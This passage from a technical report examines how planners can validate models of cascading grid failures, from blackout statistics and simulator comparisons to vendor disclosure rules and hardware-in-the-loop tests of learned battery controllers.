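and if $\lambda$ is below 1, one initial outage leads to an average total of $1/(1-\lambda)$ outages. With $m = 10$ and $q = 0.05$, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the average cascade has two outages. With $m = 2$ and $q = 0.25$, the result is the same. If the number of overloaded lines follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for random counts, even the full distribution of cascade sizes is identical, so no amount of data on sizes could separate the two.

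They would still lead to different recommendations. If a planner pays for enough spare capacity that each outage overloads one fewer line on average, $m$ falls from 10 to 9 in the first case, and the average cascade shrinks from 2 outages to about 1.8. In the second case, $m$ falls from 2 to 1, and the average shrinks from 2 to about 1.3. The spare capacity would reduce the average cascade by either 9% or 33%, and the planner can't tell which from the historical distribution.

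A new type of controller raises the same problem because the old statistics describe a grid without it. The controller may change how many plants come under stress after a failure, or how likely each is to disconnect. Carreras and colleagues are careful about this sort of limit, presenting OPA as a way to calculate the long-term risk of a grid as it evolves, not the short-term risk of a particular grid.

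Once a model has matched the statistics, others may build on it. *PowerGraph* (2024), a dataset for training neural networks, takes its cascades from a simulator called Cascades. Part of the justification for using this simulator is that it can generate a distribution of western blackouts consistent with the historical one. But a neural network trained on these cascades will learn the simulator's individual sequences of failures, and matching the overall statistics doesn't test those sequences.

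### Comparing simulators with each other

Planners can also compare two simulators without any records. Usually one is simple and steps through a series of settled states, while the other is dynamic and follows voltages, machine speeds and protection timers from moment to moment. Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, made such a comparison on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 buses. For each initial disturbance $i$, they took the set $A_i$ of lines that subsequently failed in one simulator and the set $B_i$ that failed in the other, and averaged the overlap over all $n$ disturbances:

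$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{|A_i \cup B_i|}$$

If one simulator loses lines 1, 2 and 3 and the other loses lines 2, 3 and 4, they share two of the four lines, so the overlap is 0.5. Over 336 pairs of initial line outages already known to cause large cascades, the average overlap was 0.19. For the first ten outages of each cascade, the average was 0.35, and in some cases those outages matched perfectly.

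Part of the low score comes from the difference in cascade length. The simple simulator lost 27 lines in an average cascade and the dynamic one lost 7.5, so the overlap would have been only about 0.28 even if all 7.5 had been among the 27. But the difference in length is itself a serious disagreement about what happens late in a cascade.

The two simulators' results differed even more in the worst case. In a separate set of 1,200 random pairs of outages, the largest loss was 24,602 MW in the dynamic simulator and 2,639 MW in the simple one. The dynamic simulator failed to solve its equations in about 3% of the runs and counted those runs as total blackouts. This rule has some basis, because a grid in voltage collapse has no stable solution either. But the output doesn't show whether a run failed because of a collapse or numerical trouble, so the most extreme results depend on how the researchers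 chose to count failed runs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the frequency of very large events.

Other comparisons show a similar pattern. Bialek and colleagues describe a test on a model of the Italian grid in which a simple and a dynamic simulator agreed well early in the cascades but not late. *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Cotilla-Sanchez, 2024) found an overlap of 0.56 when two lines failed at the start and 0.17 when three did, on a smaller test grid. However, all ten lines that most often started cascades in the simple simulator were also among those that most often did so in the dynamic one. If a planner only wants to know which lines to reinforce, the simple simulator may be good enough, even though it gets the path of a cascade wrong.

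Even among simple simulators, an engineer's choice of tool can affect the recommendations. Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2018) reached this conclusion in *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies* after running several widely used simulators on the same test grid.

If two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but their agreement proves much less, particularly if they share an assumption. If both assume that the forty battery plants will stay connected at 1.15, both will show the plants staying connected, and their agreement adds no evidence about the controller.

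### How many events would be enough?

Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013), in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed*, calculated that a rare event has to occur 11 times before anyone can estimate its probability to within a factor of 2 with 95% confidence. That standard is loose, since an estimate of 1% a year would mean something between 0.5% and 2%.

Even so, the western record meets it only for moderately large blackouts. In their analysis of the reported blackouts, Carreras and colleagues fitted the 102 western events above 260 MW with a curve in which the number larger than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-0.98}$. This curve implies the following counts for the 22 years of data:

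| Size of blackout | Expected number in 22 years | Years needed for 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 MW | 27 | 9 |
| Above 10,000 MW | 3 | 85 |
| Above 30,000 MW | 1 | 250 |

The blackout of August 1996 belongs in the last row. The 22 years of data contain 11 events at or above a given size only for sizes up to about 2,500 MW. Estimates for larger blackouts assume that the fitted curve continues in the same way, and no grid stays the same long enough to check that assumption. A simulator can produce any number of large blackouts in an afternoon, but these additional events don't correct the simulator's own errors.

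### What a clean record proves

For a new controller, the number of recorded failures may be zero. Suppose the controller fails in any given disturbance with probability $p$, and disturbances are independent of one another. The probability of getting through $n$ disturbances without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

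$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If $p$ were higher than this bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. For large $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$.

If the forty battery plants have been through 20 disturbances without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per disturbance is $1 - 0.05^{1/20}$, or about 14%. The record is therefore compatible with a controller that fails in one disturbance out of seven. The plants would need 299 disturbances without a failure to bring the bound down to 1%, and the count would start again after every retraining.

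Forty plants went through each disturbance, which makes 800 clean records, but these support a bound of about 0.4% only if each plant failed or survived independently of the others. All forty run the same policy. If they had also measured the same voltage, the other thirty-nine records from each disturbance would have added no information to the first.

In reality the voltages differ somewhat, so the truth is in between. Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for correlated samples like this. If $\rho$ is the correlation between plants in the same disturbance, the 800 records are worth roughly

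$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{800}{1 + 39\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$ that is 163 records and a bound of 2%. With $\rho = 0.5$ it is 39 records and a bound of 7%. The difficulty is that planners would estimate $\rho$ from how often plants fail together, and in a clean record none have failed. The figure of 0.4% therefore depends on an assumption of independence that the records can't support and the shared controller makes implausible.

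In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that testing cannot feasibly establish the failure rate that regulators want for critical aircraft software, which is around one failure per billion hours. By the bound above, it would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. They also argued that using several independently written versions of a program would not get around this, because nobody could show that the versions would fail independently. The forty plants are in a worse position because they don't have different versions.

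Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian methods. If an observer starts with no particular view of the failure rate, a long clean record gives only about a 50% chance of another clean record of the same length. For the forty plants, an observer who starts by considering every value of $p$ equally likely should put the chance of another 20 clean disturbances at 21/41, or 51%. The observer can be much more confident than that only if they were already confident, before the testing began, that the failure rate was low.

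Later Bayesian work tried to use such prior confidence without overstating it. In 2013, Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo proposed that assessors start with a probability that the software has no relevant faults, then spread the remaining probability over possible failure rates in the least favourable way. Suppose an assessor gives the shared controller a 50% chance of never failing in disturbances of this kind. After 20 clean disturbances, the chance of another 20 is at least 83%, whatever the failure rate is if the controller has a fault.

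That is a large improvement on 51%, but almost all of the improvement comes from the initial 50%. For conventional software, an assessor might defend such a figure with evidence about the design process or with mathematical proofs. It is much harder to see what would justify it for a large neural network whose response nobody has examined outside the recorded range.

### Two controllers with the same record

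All of these calculations assume that the next disturbance resembles the recorded ones. None of the 20 disturbances took the voltage above 1.05, so neither the 14% bound nor the 0.4% one applies at 1.15. Two simple controllers show why. Let $v$ be the voltage relative to nominal, and let $u$ be the reactive power that a plant absorbs, as a fraction of its maximum:

$$u_A = 6\,(v-1)$$

$$u_B = 6\,(v-1) - 18\,\max(0,\; v-1.05)$$

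| Voltage | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.10 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 1.15 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

At voltages up to 1.05, the extra term in controller B is zero, so the two controllers behave identically. At 1.15, controller A absorbs reactive power at 90% of its maximum, which lowers the voltage, while controller B supplies reactive power at 90% of its maximum, which raises the voltage further.

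Both controllers make the operating record equally probable, so by Bayes' rule the record does not change the odds between them. This would still be true after 20,000 clean disturbances in the same range.

Controller B is also a plausible design. Many neural networks consist of units that calculate $\max(0, \cdot)$ of a weighted sum, and the extra term has this form. If a unit outputs zero for every situation in training, the training algorithm gets no signal to correct it. Engineers usually have good reasons to expect something closer to A, such as a training reward for holding the voltage steady or a simulator that covered a wider range than the real plants have seen. But these reasons come from knowing how the controller was built and trained, not from the operating record.

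### Near misses and moderate disturbances

Records are more useful when they extend a little beyond normal operation. After the 1996 outage, the western grid's coordinating body required plants to run baseline performance tests and update them every five years. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the Bonneville Power Administration also began recording in 1999 how several generators responded to real disturbances, and used the recordings to check its generator models. These disturbances were ordinary, but each tested part of a model that planners would later need for a more severe disturbance.

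Checking a model of a single generator is easier than checking a model of the whole grid. Shetye, Jang and Overbye (2018) noted in *System Dynamic Model Validation using Real-Time Models and PMU Data* that several papers had validated individual components but few had considered the whole system model. Grid organisations have validated system models against particular events. For example, *Model Validation and System Performance Analysis for PDCI RAS Event* (2014), by the western grid's reliability body, WECC, covers an event on 30 May 2013.

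A 2013 presentation published by NASPI, a North American group that promotes synchronised grid measurements, compares a simulation with a recording of a high-voltage direct-current link that began to oscillate in January 2008. It concludes that the simulation "compares fairly well" with the recording, but the simulated oscillation had a frequency of 2.3 Hz and the real one was between 3.8 and 4.3 Hz. Whether that error of at least 39% is acceptable depends on what the planner will use the model for. A planner tuning a damping control to the oscillation's frequency would probably call the simulation a failure.

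Records of moderate disturbances can show that a model is wrong more easily than they can show that it is right. A model that gets the grid's response wrong at 1.07 times nominal voltage should not be trusted at 1.15. If it gets the response right at 1.07, how much that supports its prediction at 1.15 depends on whether the grid's behavior changes smoothly or abruptly between the two. A line's heating changes smoothly with current, so a correct prediction at moderate current supports one at a somewhat higher current. Protection and control software can switch abruptly at a threshold, so a correct prediction just below the threshold is almost no evidence of what happens above it.

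The same problem limits what planners can infer from small cascades. The utility log at the start of this section contains 1,098 cascades that spread beyond the first outages, plenty to estimate how failures spread early on. But simple and dynamic simulators tend to agree about that early stage. They diverge later, when voltage collapse and loss of synchronism can dominate, and small cascades end before then.

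The evidence is weaker still for models that cover several sectors, since the comparisons above all concern electricity. Investigators could in principle use a severe winter storm or flood to test a combined model of power, gas and water, and more public data on such events is now available. *A Resilience Evaluation Framework for Electric Distribution Systems* (2026) describes county-level outage records covering several years in the United States, and studies that used outage data from the 2021 Texas winter storm. It also notes that these records alone are not enough to test how different assumptions about fragile equipment, network layout and repairs would have changed the outcome. For a combined model, investigators would also need to know when each compressor, pump and telecoms site lost power and when it failed, as timed by synchronized clocks.

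For the forty battery plants, a near miss at one site can provide evidence about the whole fleet. Voltage varies from site to site, so the plant at the weakest point of the grid will sometimes reach 1.08 or 1.10 while the others stay within the normal range. Because all forty run the same policy, a recording from that plant is evidence about how the other thirty-nine controllers would respond to the same inputs. This makes a single unusual record more useful than it would be if the policies differed, even though the shared policy makes the 800 records nearly useless as independent trials. If the plant behaved well at 1.10, its recording would halve the gap between the highest recorded voltage and 1.15 for the whole fleet, provided that the plant had a working recorder and the owner knew which version of the policy was running. The recording would still come from one plant on a grid that the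 other thirty-nine were holding steady, so it would not show what happens when all forty respond at once.

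## What must vendors disclose before a controller can be modelled?

To simulate the forty battery plants beyond their recorded range, planners need the vendor to give them a copy of the controller version the plants are running. Manufacturers and planners have argued for years over how much manufacturers should disclose about ordinary solar, wind and battery plants, and much of that experience also applies to learned controllers.

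### Four ways to hand over a controller

| Form | What the planner receives | What the planner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Generic library model | Standard equations built into the simulation program, plus settings for the plant | Every equation and setting, but not whether the equations fit this product |
| Vendor-written model | The manufacturer's own description of its product, usually compiled | The response to any simulated disturbance, and any settings the vendor exposes |
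| Black-box model compiled from the real code | The product's control code, as a file that runs but cannot be read | The response of the actual control logic, and any exposed settings |
| Source code or trained weights | The controller itself | All of the above, plus the internal logic or arithmetic |

A generic model is fully open to inspection, but its structure is fixed. If the real plant has a protection function that the model library lacks, changing the settings will not add it. The Energy Systems Integration Group's *June 24 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025) warns that developers who use library models may wrongly believe that their plant complies with the grid's rules.

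The obvious generic model of a learned controller would be a simple curve fitted to the operating record. For the battery plants, this curve could be the line $u = 6(v-1)$, which matches controllers A and B from the previous section equally well up to $v = 1.05$. At $v = 1.15$, the line predicts that both will absorb reactive power, but B would supply it.

A model compiled from the real code avoids this error, provided that the plant runs the same code. At a workshop whose slides NERC (2025) published, Samir Dahal of the turbine manufacturer Siemens Gamesa explained that each of his company's simulation models corresponds to one software version.

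That link can break once the model leaves the manufacturer. A developer combines the turbine model with models of the transformers and cables, then submits the result to the grid operator. Siemens Gamesa doesn't routinely see these submissions, and Dahal reported "significant discrepancies between provided and submitted models". ESIG's *September 23 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025) describes a plant whose model responded very well to simulated disturbances and passed the grid operator's tests, but whose equipment behaved abnormally in the field. The documentation, the model and the field settings used different names for the same things, so it was hard to tell what was installed.

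### How well current models match the plants

A survey by NERC (2025) shows how common such mismatches are. In June 2024, NERC asked the owners of inverter-based plants for their protection settings, control modes, reactive power capability and model parameters. So few replied by the September deadline that NERC extended it to November.

For 150 plants, NERC compared the settings that owners reported from the field, the owners' model files and the interconnection-wide model, which combines the models of all plants on a synchronised grid. The table gives the share of cases in which each pair matched.

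| Setting | Field and owner's file | Owner's file and wide model | Field and wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Frequency below which the plant responds | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| Frequency above which the plant responds | 40% | 70% | 33% |
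| Voltage below which ride-through mode starts | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| Voltage above which ride-through mode starts | 52% | 66% | 37% |

Ride-through mode is the control mode that an inverter enters when the voltage is far from normal. The thresholds for entering it matter a great deal in a cascade, and the low-voltage threshold had the worst match of all. Planners usually knew whether a plant would respond to frequency, but often had the wrong numbers for how it would respond.

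These figures probably overstate the error in the models somewhat. NERC compared documents and did not inspect plants, and owners made mistakes in the documents. The high-frequency response that owners typed in from their model matched their model file in only 69% of cases. The percentages also don't show whether a mismatch was large or trivial. However, owners with poor records may have been less likely to reply, which would make the figures understate the error.

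Several owners relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. About two-thirds of the protection settings were tighter than the inverter's maximum capability, so manufacturers' data sheets are no substitute for the field settings. A planner who assumed plants would stay connected as long as their hardware allowed would be too optimistic.

These are all ordinary settings that an engineer can write on a form. If owners can't reliably report a voltage threshold, they are unlikely to know which neural network weights their plant is running.

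### What regulators require for inverter plants

NERC followed the survey with its May 2025 alert. NERC wants owners to obtain validation reports that cover the specific product version and explain any mismatch. A second report should map each model parameter to an equipment setting, so that engineers can carry a change in one over to the other. Planners should also review attestations of model quality.

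NERC recommends that owners, as part of tracking firmware, check that the model still matches before they install an update. It also suggests that their contracts with manufacturers require model support for the life of the plant. Both requests are sensible, but they are voluntary, like the rest of the alert.

Binding rules are taking longer. In October 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the United States, issued Order No. 901, *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources*. The order required NERC to write standards on data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and performance, and to submit the last of them by 4 November 2026.

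Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* reports that FERC had approved the standards on performance and disturbance recording by July 2025, and that it approved those on modelling on 19 February 2026. The last group was still in NERC's own process in August 2026. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) reports that the planning standard had passed its final ballot, while the standards for operational studies had passed an earlier ballot and still needed a final one. A separate NERC project on EMT modelling was on hold.

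NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2025) acknowledges that the older modelling standards specified methods that left most of an inverter plant's parameters unchecked. Under the new standards, described in FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), plant owners must give planners phasor models and, for the larger inverter plants, EMT models. For the interconnection-wide model, owners can still submit a generic library model, a vendor-written one or both. Planners must compare their model of the wider system with the system's actual behaviour at least once every two years.

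NERC's *FERC Order No. 901 Summary of Milestone 3 Standards Development Update* gives 1 January 2030 as the date for full implementation. Many models in use before then may therefore have the faults NERC found in its survey.

### Similar rules for data centres

Large computing loads raise the same problem on the demand side. On 22 July 2026, data centres in the territory of Dominion, a Virginia utility, cut their demand by about 3.8 GW after a fault that the grid's protection had cleared as expected. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) cites this event in explaining NERC's work on new standards for such sites.

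FERC had already ordered NERC to file the first of these standards by the end of 2026. The August draft required data centres to supply their settings for disconnecting, riding through a disturbance and recovering from it, and the expected use of their computing equipment. They would have to update this data at least every 13 months and document that the model's site-specific settings matched the equipment. This documentation would check the model's parameters, but in August NERC's working group was still planning to request a separate standard on validating the models against measurements.

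Similar requirements have been proposed for data centres, but they were not yet in force at the start of December. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the rules would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

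In its *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), a voluntary alert from May on the same loads, NERC asks planners to review their studies when a site switches to a significantly different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, even if the electrical equipment stays the same. A similar review would also suit learned controllers, because retraining can change a controller's behaviour while the hardware and the settings on the form stay the same.

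### What a learned controller adds to the list

None of these rules was written for trained policies. To simulate the forty battery plants, a planner would need five more things from the vendor.

The most important disclosure is a runnable copy of the exact controller version in service. The copy must include the processing around the neural network, such as how the software filters and scales the voltage measurement, how often it runs, and what data it keeps from earlier measurements. If a network trained on voltage as a fraction of its nominal value receives volts instead, its output will be meaningless even if every weight is correct.

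The parameter check could then be easier than it is today. The vendor can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes if any part of the file does. If the hash of the plant's file matches that of the planner's copy, the two files are almost certainly identical. This comparison would replace the long lists of settings that owners in NERC's survey found hard to fill in, but it would cover only the software, not the sensors or protection around it.

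Planners also need to know which combinations of inputs the training data covers, not just the minimum and maximum of each input. Ten inputs divided into five bands each give $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, combinations. A training run of one million steps can visit at most about a tenth of them, and in practice far fewer, because most steps resemble the one before. The data could include many states with high voltage and many with full discharge, but none with both. The vendor would have to supply either the training data or a tool that measures how far a given state lies from it. If the controller was trained in simulation, planners would also want to know which simulator was used, since its errors may have shaped the policy.

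The vendor should also document what happens when a measurement is missing, frozen or impossible. Suppose the battery controllers replace a missing voltage reading with zero. The controllers would then receive the same input as in a total voltage collapse, and might supply as much reactive power as they can. If a telecoms failure removed the reading at all forty plants on an evening when voltage was already high, the plants would push it higher. A planner can't find this problem using a model that always receives perfect measurements.

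Limits and overrides are the conventional code that restricts what the network can do. They may be more useful to a planner than the weights. Suppose the vendor of controller B adds a rule that the plant must never supply reactive power when the voltage is above 1.05. At 1.15 the network still outputs a command to supply 90% of the maximum, but the rule changes this to zero. An engineer can read that rule, test it and rely on it without understanding the network, and it would still apply after retraining if the vendor left it unchanged. The rule limits the harm B can do, although B is still not a good controller because the plant fails to absorb any reactive power.

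Planners need a retraining log that lists the date of each new version, the data and reward used to train it, the tests it passed, and the plants that received it. If the vendor updates ten plants a week, the fleet will run two versions at once for most of a month. A planner who assumes a single version could misjudge both the average response and the risk of common-mode failure.

### The EU AI Act and security guidance

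The European Union's AI Act covers much of this list. The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating. The provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation that describes the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, the architecture, what the system optimises, the origin and main characteristics of the training data, the required input data, known limitations, signed test reports, and changes over the system's life.

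A planner would still have trouble using the documentation, which exists mainly for the authorities. The company that runs the AI system gets instructions for use, but a grid operator that only has to model someone else's battery plant has no general right to the documentation or the instructions. The Act doesn't require vendors to supply a copy of the system that outsiders can run in a simulation.

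It is also unclear which controllers count as safety components under the Act. The preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. This suggests alarms and monitoring more than a battery's main controller. The Act's general definition is broader and includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A vendor could plausibly argue that a controller trained to trade energy falls outside both descriptions.

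These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for this category of system.

CISA and its partner agencies address the planner's problem more directly in their guidance on AI in industrial control. They tell owners to demand that vendors disclose how AI is built into their products, and to watch for drift after installation. But the guidance is voluntary and meant for the plant's owner, so a grid operator would still depend on the owner to ask the right questions and pass on the answers.

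### Trade secrets, security and cost

Vendors have reasonable objections to disclosing all this, first because a controller may be their most valuable product. Black-box models were meant to protect conventional code, but they protect a learned controller less well, because a competitor who can run the model without limit can record millions of inputs and outputs and train an imitation.

Confidential test access would reduce that risk. The vendor, or a laboratory that both sides trust, runs the controller and returns only its responses to the planner's scenarios. This works well for one plant but is awkward for a cascade study, because controllers from several vendors have to run together and exchange values with the simulated grid many times a second. The models would probably have to sit in one secure facility. The AI Act similarly lets regulators demand source code only if they need it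 to judge compliance and other tests and documents have proved insufficient.

Security is a more serious objection. An attacker with the weights could search for false measurements that make a controller disconnect, and since all forty plants share a policy, the same measurements would work on all of them. But a planner needs to run much the same search to find out whether a real disturbance could have that effect. The risk justifies restricting who holds the file and logging each use, but not preventing everyone outside the vendor from testing the controller, particularly as an attacker might also extract the file from a stolen device.

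The third objection is cost. The new modelling standards excuse owners of existing plants from supplying an EMT model if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Six grid operators, including those of Texas and New York, objected that this shifted the burden to planners, who know less about the plants. FERC sided with NERC, which had argued that without the exemption owners would have to stress their plants deliberately to build the models themselves, which would be expensive and pose some risk to the grid. Owners must document that the manufacturer's support has ended, and planners can then use a generic EMT model.

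FERC's decision is defensible for plants that already exist, but planners should not want a generic model for a learned controller. Escrow could prevent the same dispute in future. When the plant opens, the vendor would deposit the controller, its training records and the tools to run it with an independent party, which would release them if the vendor closes or drops the product. This takes little effort while the files are at hand, but it can't be done once they are lost. Even a solvent vendor may be slow to help. Dahal put Siemens Gamesa's support backlog at more than six months.

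FERC estimates that the paperwork for one of the new data standards will take a plant owner eight hours a year, at a cost of about $508. That excludes the much larger cost of building and testing the models, and the cost of delay. A plant whose developer submits a better model may need new studies before it can connect, and ESIG's June 2025 notes describe how this discourages developers from updating their models.

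Attestations are the easiest way to answer all three objections. The vendor signs a statement that, for example, the model's hash matches the installed file and that training covered voltages up to 1.20. The planner sees no secrets but has no independent evidence. Attestations are most useful when the planner can check a few plants at random and false statements are penalized. An attestation alone would not have caught the plant in ESIG's September notes if the signers believed their model was right.

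A reasonable minimum would be for vendors to provide a runnable copy of the controller under a confidentiality agreement, readable code for its overrides, and a hash of the software installed at each plant. The weights could stay in escrow for most purposes.

### What the weights leave open

Full disclosure would still let a planner determine whether the plant has controller A or controller B, which can't be done from operating records. The planner would enter a voltage of 1.15 into the disclosed file and run it once.

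This works because the example has a single input. A real controller might also receive frequency, current, the battery's charge, prices and its own recent actions, and the planner would have to know all their values in the extreme state. Some tools can prove that a network's output stays within bounds for every input in a given range. But Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from $\max(0,\cdot)$ units. All known methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows, so the tools are most useful for small networks and narrow questions.

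A larger difficulty is that the controllers change the voltage to which they respond. Suppose a disturbance would hold the voltage at 1.15 if the plants did nothing. Let $s$ be the fall in voltage, as a fraction of nominal, when all forty plants absorb as much reactive power as they can. If each controller acts on the voltage from one step earlier, then

$$v_{t+1} = 1.15 - s\,u(v_t)$$

where $u$ is the response of controller A, which had seemed the safe one, capped at 1. These are the results for two invented grids:

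| Step | Voltage with $s = 0.10$ | Voltage with $s = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.150 | 1.150 |
| 1 | 1.060 | 0.970 |
| 2 | 1.114 | 1.186 |
| 3 | 1.082 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 1.101 | 1.210 |

On the first grid, the voltage settles near 1.094. On the second, the plants overcorrect, and the voltage keeps jumping between 0.95 and 1.21, which is worse than if they had done nothing. Both grids have the same controller and weights. The difference comes from $s$, which depends on the network, and from the delay, which depends on the plant's sensors and electronics. The vendor's file contains neither. The planner also needs to know whether the plant's protection would disconnect it before the second step.

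## What does testing the real controller against a simulated grid establish?

A vendor's file leaves out the sensors, delays and protection around the controller. A hardware-in-the-loop test can include some of them, because engineers wire the real controller to a simulated grid that runs in real time. They can then put the simulated grid into a state that no operator would allow on the real one, and record what the controller does.

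### How the loop works

Suppose engineers want to test one of the forty battery controllers at 1.15 times nominal voltage. They connect a spare unit to a real-time simulator, a computer that models both the grid and the plant's power electronics. The simulator and the controller then repeat four steps:

1. The simulator solves the grid's equations for the next instant and gets, say, a voltage of 1.15 at the plant.
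2. Its output cards turn this value into a small analogue signal, often within ±10 volts, like the one the controller would get from its sensors in the plant.
3. The controller reads the signal and sends back commands, such as the pulses that switch an inverter's transistors on and off.
4. The simulator applies these commands to its model of the inverter and uses the resulting current to calculate the next voltage.

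The simulator has to compute each time step in less time than the step represents, or the controller will receive an outdated voltage. *Consideration of Control-Loop Interaction in Transient Stability of Grid-Following Inverters* (2026) uses a step of 200 nanoseconds to test the controller of a 1 MVA inverter through voltage dips, phase jumps and changes in input power. A step of 50 microseconds is short enough for slower equipment.

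This deadline limits the size of the simulated grid. One 16-core simulator at RTE, which operates the French transmission grid, can handle a large direct-current link and a few hundred buses around it. The largest map of the western North American grid in the OPA study had 19,402 buses. Engineers therefore often replace most of the network with a simple equivalent, which may omit details like the transformer setting that mattered at Granada.

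Even so, a single test at 1.15 would show whether the plant's controller absorbs reactive power or supplies it. No operating record can show this, because controllers A and B behave identically up to 1.05. The test measures the device itself, including its processing delay.

Engineers can also use the loop to find the point at which behaviour changes. *Unified Energy Function Tailored to Inverter-Based Resources with PI Controllers* (2026) predicted that a conventional inverter would lose synchronism with the grid if a fault lasted longer than 18.2 milliseconds. With the real controller in the loop, the system stayed stable up to 19.7 milliseconds and became unstable at 19.8. The prediction was about 8% too low, erring on the safe side, but the simulated grid was only a single inverter connected to an ideal voltage source.

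### Tests that pass real power

In the test above, only signals pass between the controller and the simulator. Power hardware-in-the-loop testing also includes the inverter itself, so that real current flows through its transistors, filters and protection. An amplifier turns the simulated voltage into a real one, and sensors send the measured current back to the simulator. *Power-Hardware-in-the-Loop Experiments of a Microgrid With a Grid-Forming Battery Inverter* (2025) describes such a test for the microgrid at Borrego Springs, California, before its upgraded battery inverter went into service. The test covered planned disconnection from the main grid and changes in load afterwards.

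The amplifier and sensors add a delay that does not exist in the real circuit, and this delay can make the test unstable. Suppose the simulated grid is a source of voltage $E$ behind a resistance $Z_s$, and the equipment acts as a resistance $Z_h$. If the simulator always works with the current from one step earlier, then

$$v_{t+1} = E - \frac{Z_s}{Z_h}\,v_t$$

With $E = 1$, $Z_s/Z_h = 0.5$ and a starting voltage of 1, the voltage goes through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625 and settles at 0.67, which is the correct answer. With a ratio of 1.2, it goes through −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, and the swings keep growing, although the real circuit would settle at 0.45.

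A weak grid has a large $Z_s$, so the problem tends to be worst in the states that matter for cascades, after several lines have disconnected. The problem also looks a lot like a real instability. On the second invented grid in the previous section, the battery plants' own delay made the voltage jump up and down, so an engineer who sees such jumps in a power test has to work out whether the plant or the amplifier caused them.

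*Real-Time Simulation and Hardware-in-the-Loop Approaches for Integrating Renewable Energy Sources* (2017) lists several remedies, including filtering the measured current and extrapolating it to compensate for the delay. Filtering can stabilise the loop, but it also removes some of the fast behaviour the engineers wanted to see. According to *Using Power-Hardware-in-the-Loop Experiments together with Co-simulation for the Holistic Validation* (2017), linear amplifiers have short delays and fewer stability problems, while cheaper amplifiers have longer delays and lower accuracy.

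### Replica control cabinets

Engineers have the longest experience with this kind of testing on high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) links, which carry power between grids or over long distances. Vendors usually supply only black-box models of their controls, and according to IEEE PES's *Using replica converter models for HVDC system simulations*, many grid operators have turned to replicas instead. A replica is a copy of the converter station's control cabinets that runs the same software but is connected to a simulator.

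RTE decided to buy a physical replica after an accident on IFA2000, a 2,000 MW connection between France and England. Vernay, Drouet D'Aubigny and colleagues describe the accident in *New HVDC LCC replica platform to improve the study and maintenance*. A few months after the link's controls had been replaced, a wrong current measurement set off a sequence in which one pole of a circuit breaker failed. Half of the connection was out of service for several weeks. The manufacturer's EMT model could not reproduce the event, even with the manufacturer's help, but a physical replica at the factory could. The model's code differed from the real software in many ways, and its developers had left the company.

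RTE's own replica entered service in Paris in January 2017. It has nine cabinets and exchanges 415 signals with the simulator. Vernay and colleagues tested it against a real event from late 2016, when a subsea cable failed during a storm. They estimated the type and timing of the fault from the station's recordings, then simulated it. The simulated voltage and current matched the recordings well, but the replica shut down the converters about 30 milliseconds too early. The real controls had taken a few hundred milliseconds. Vernay and colleagues found the difference hard to explain but noted that the replica lacks a cabinet that sits between the controls and the high-power switches on site.

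This is better evidence than most matches with past events, because the engineers used the installed control code and could not adjust it to fit. They chose the details of the fault, but these affect the first moments of the event more than the controls' later actions. The 30 milliseconds also give a rough idea of the timing error that can remain even in a careful copy.

RTE also tests new software versions on the replica before installing them. But replicas are expensive. Vogel (2026), in *Cyber-Physical Real-time Simulation of Digitalized Power Systems*, says that the controls of an HVDC system fill about eight to ten cabinets per terminal, and that Britain's National HVDC Centre plans to host 28 replicas. The expense makes sense for links that carry hundreds or thousands of megawatts each. A spare controller for the battery plants would be much smaller and cheaper, and one could serve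 all forty plants if they really are identical.

### Using the test to validate a model

A planner can't put forty real plants in a laboratory, so most cascade studies will still use models of the controllers. The test is mainly useful for checking these models. Engineers give the device and the model the same extreme input, compare the two responses, and decide whether the difference is acceptable.

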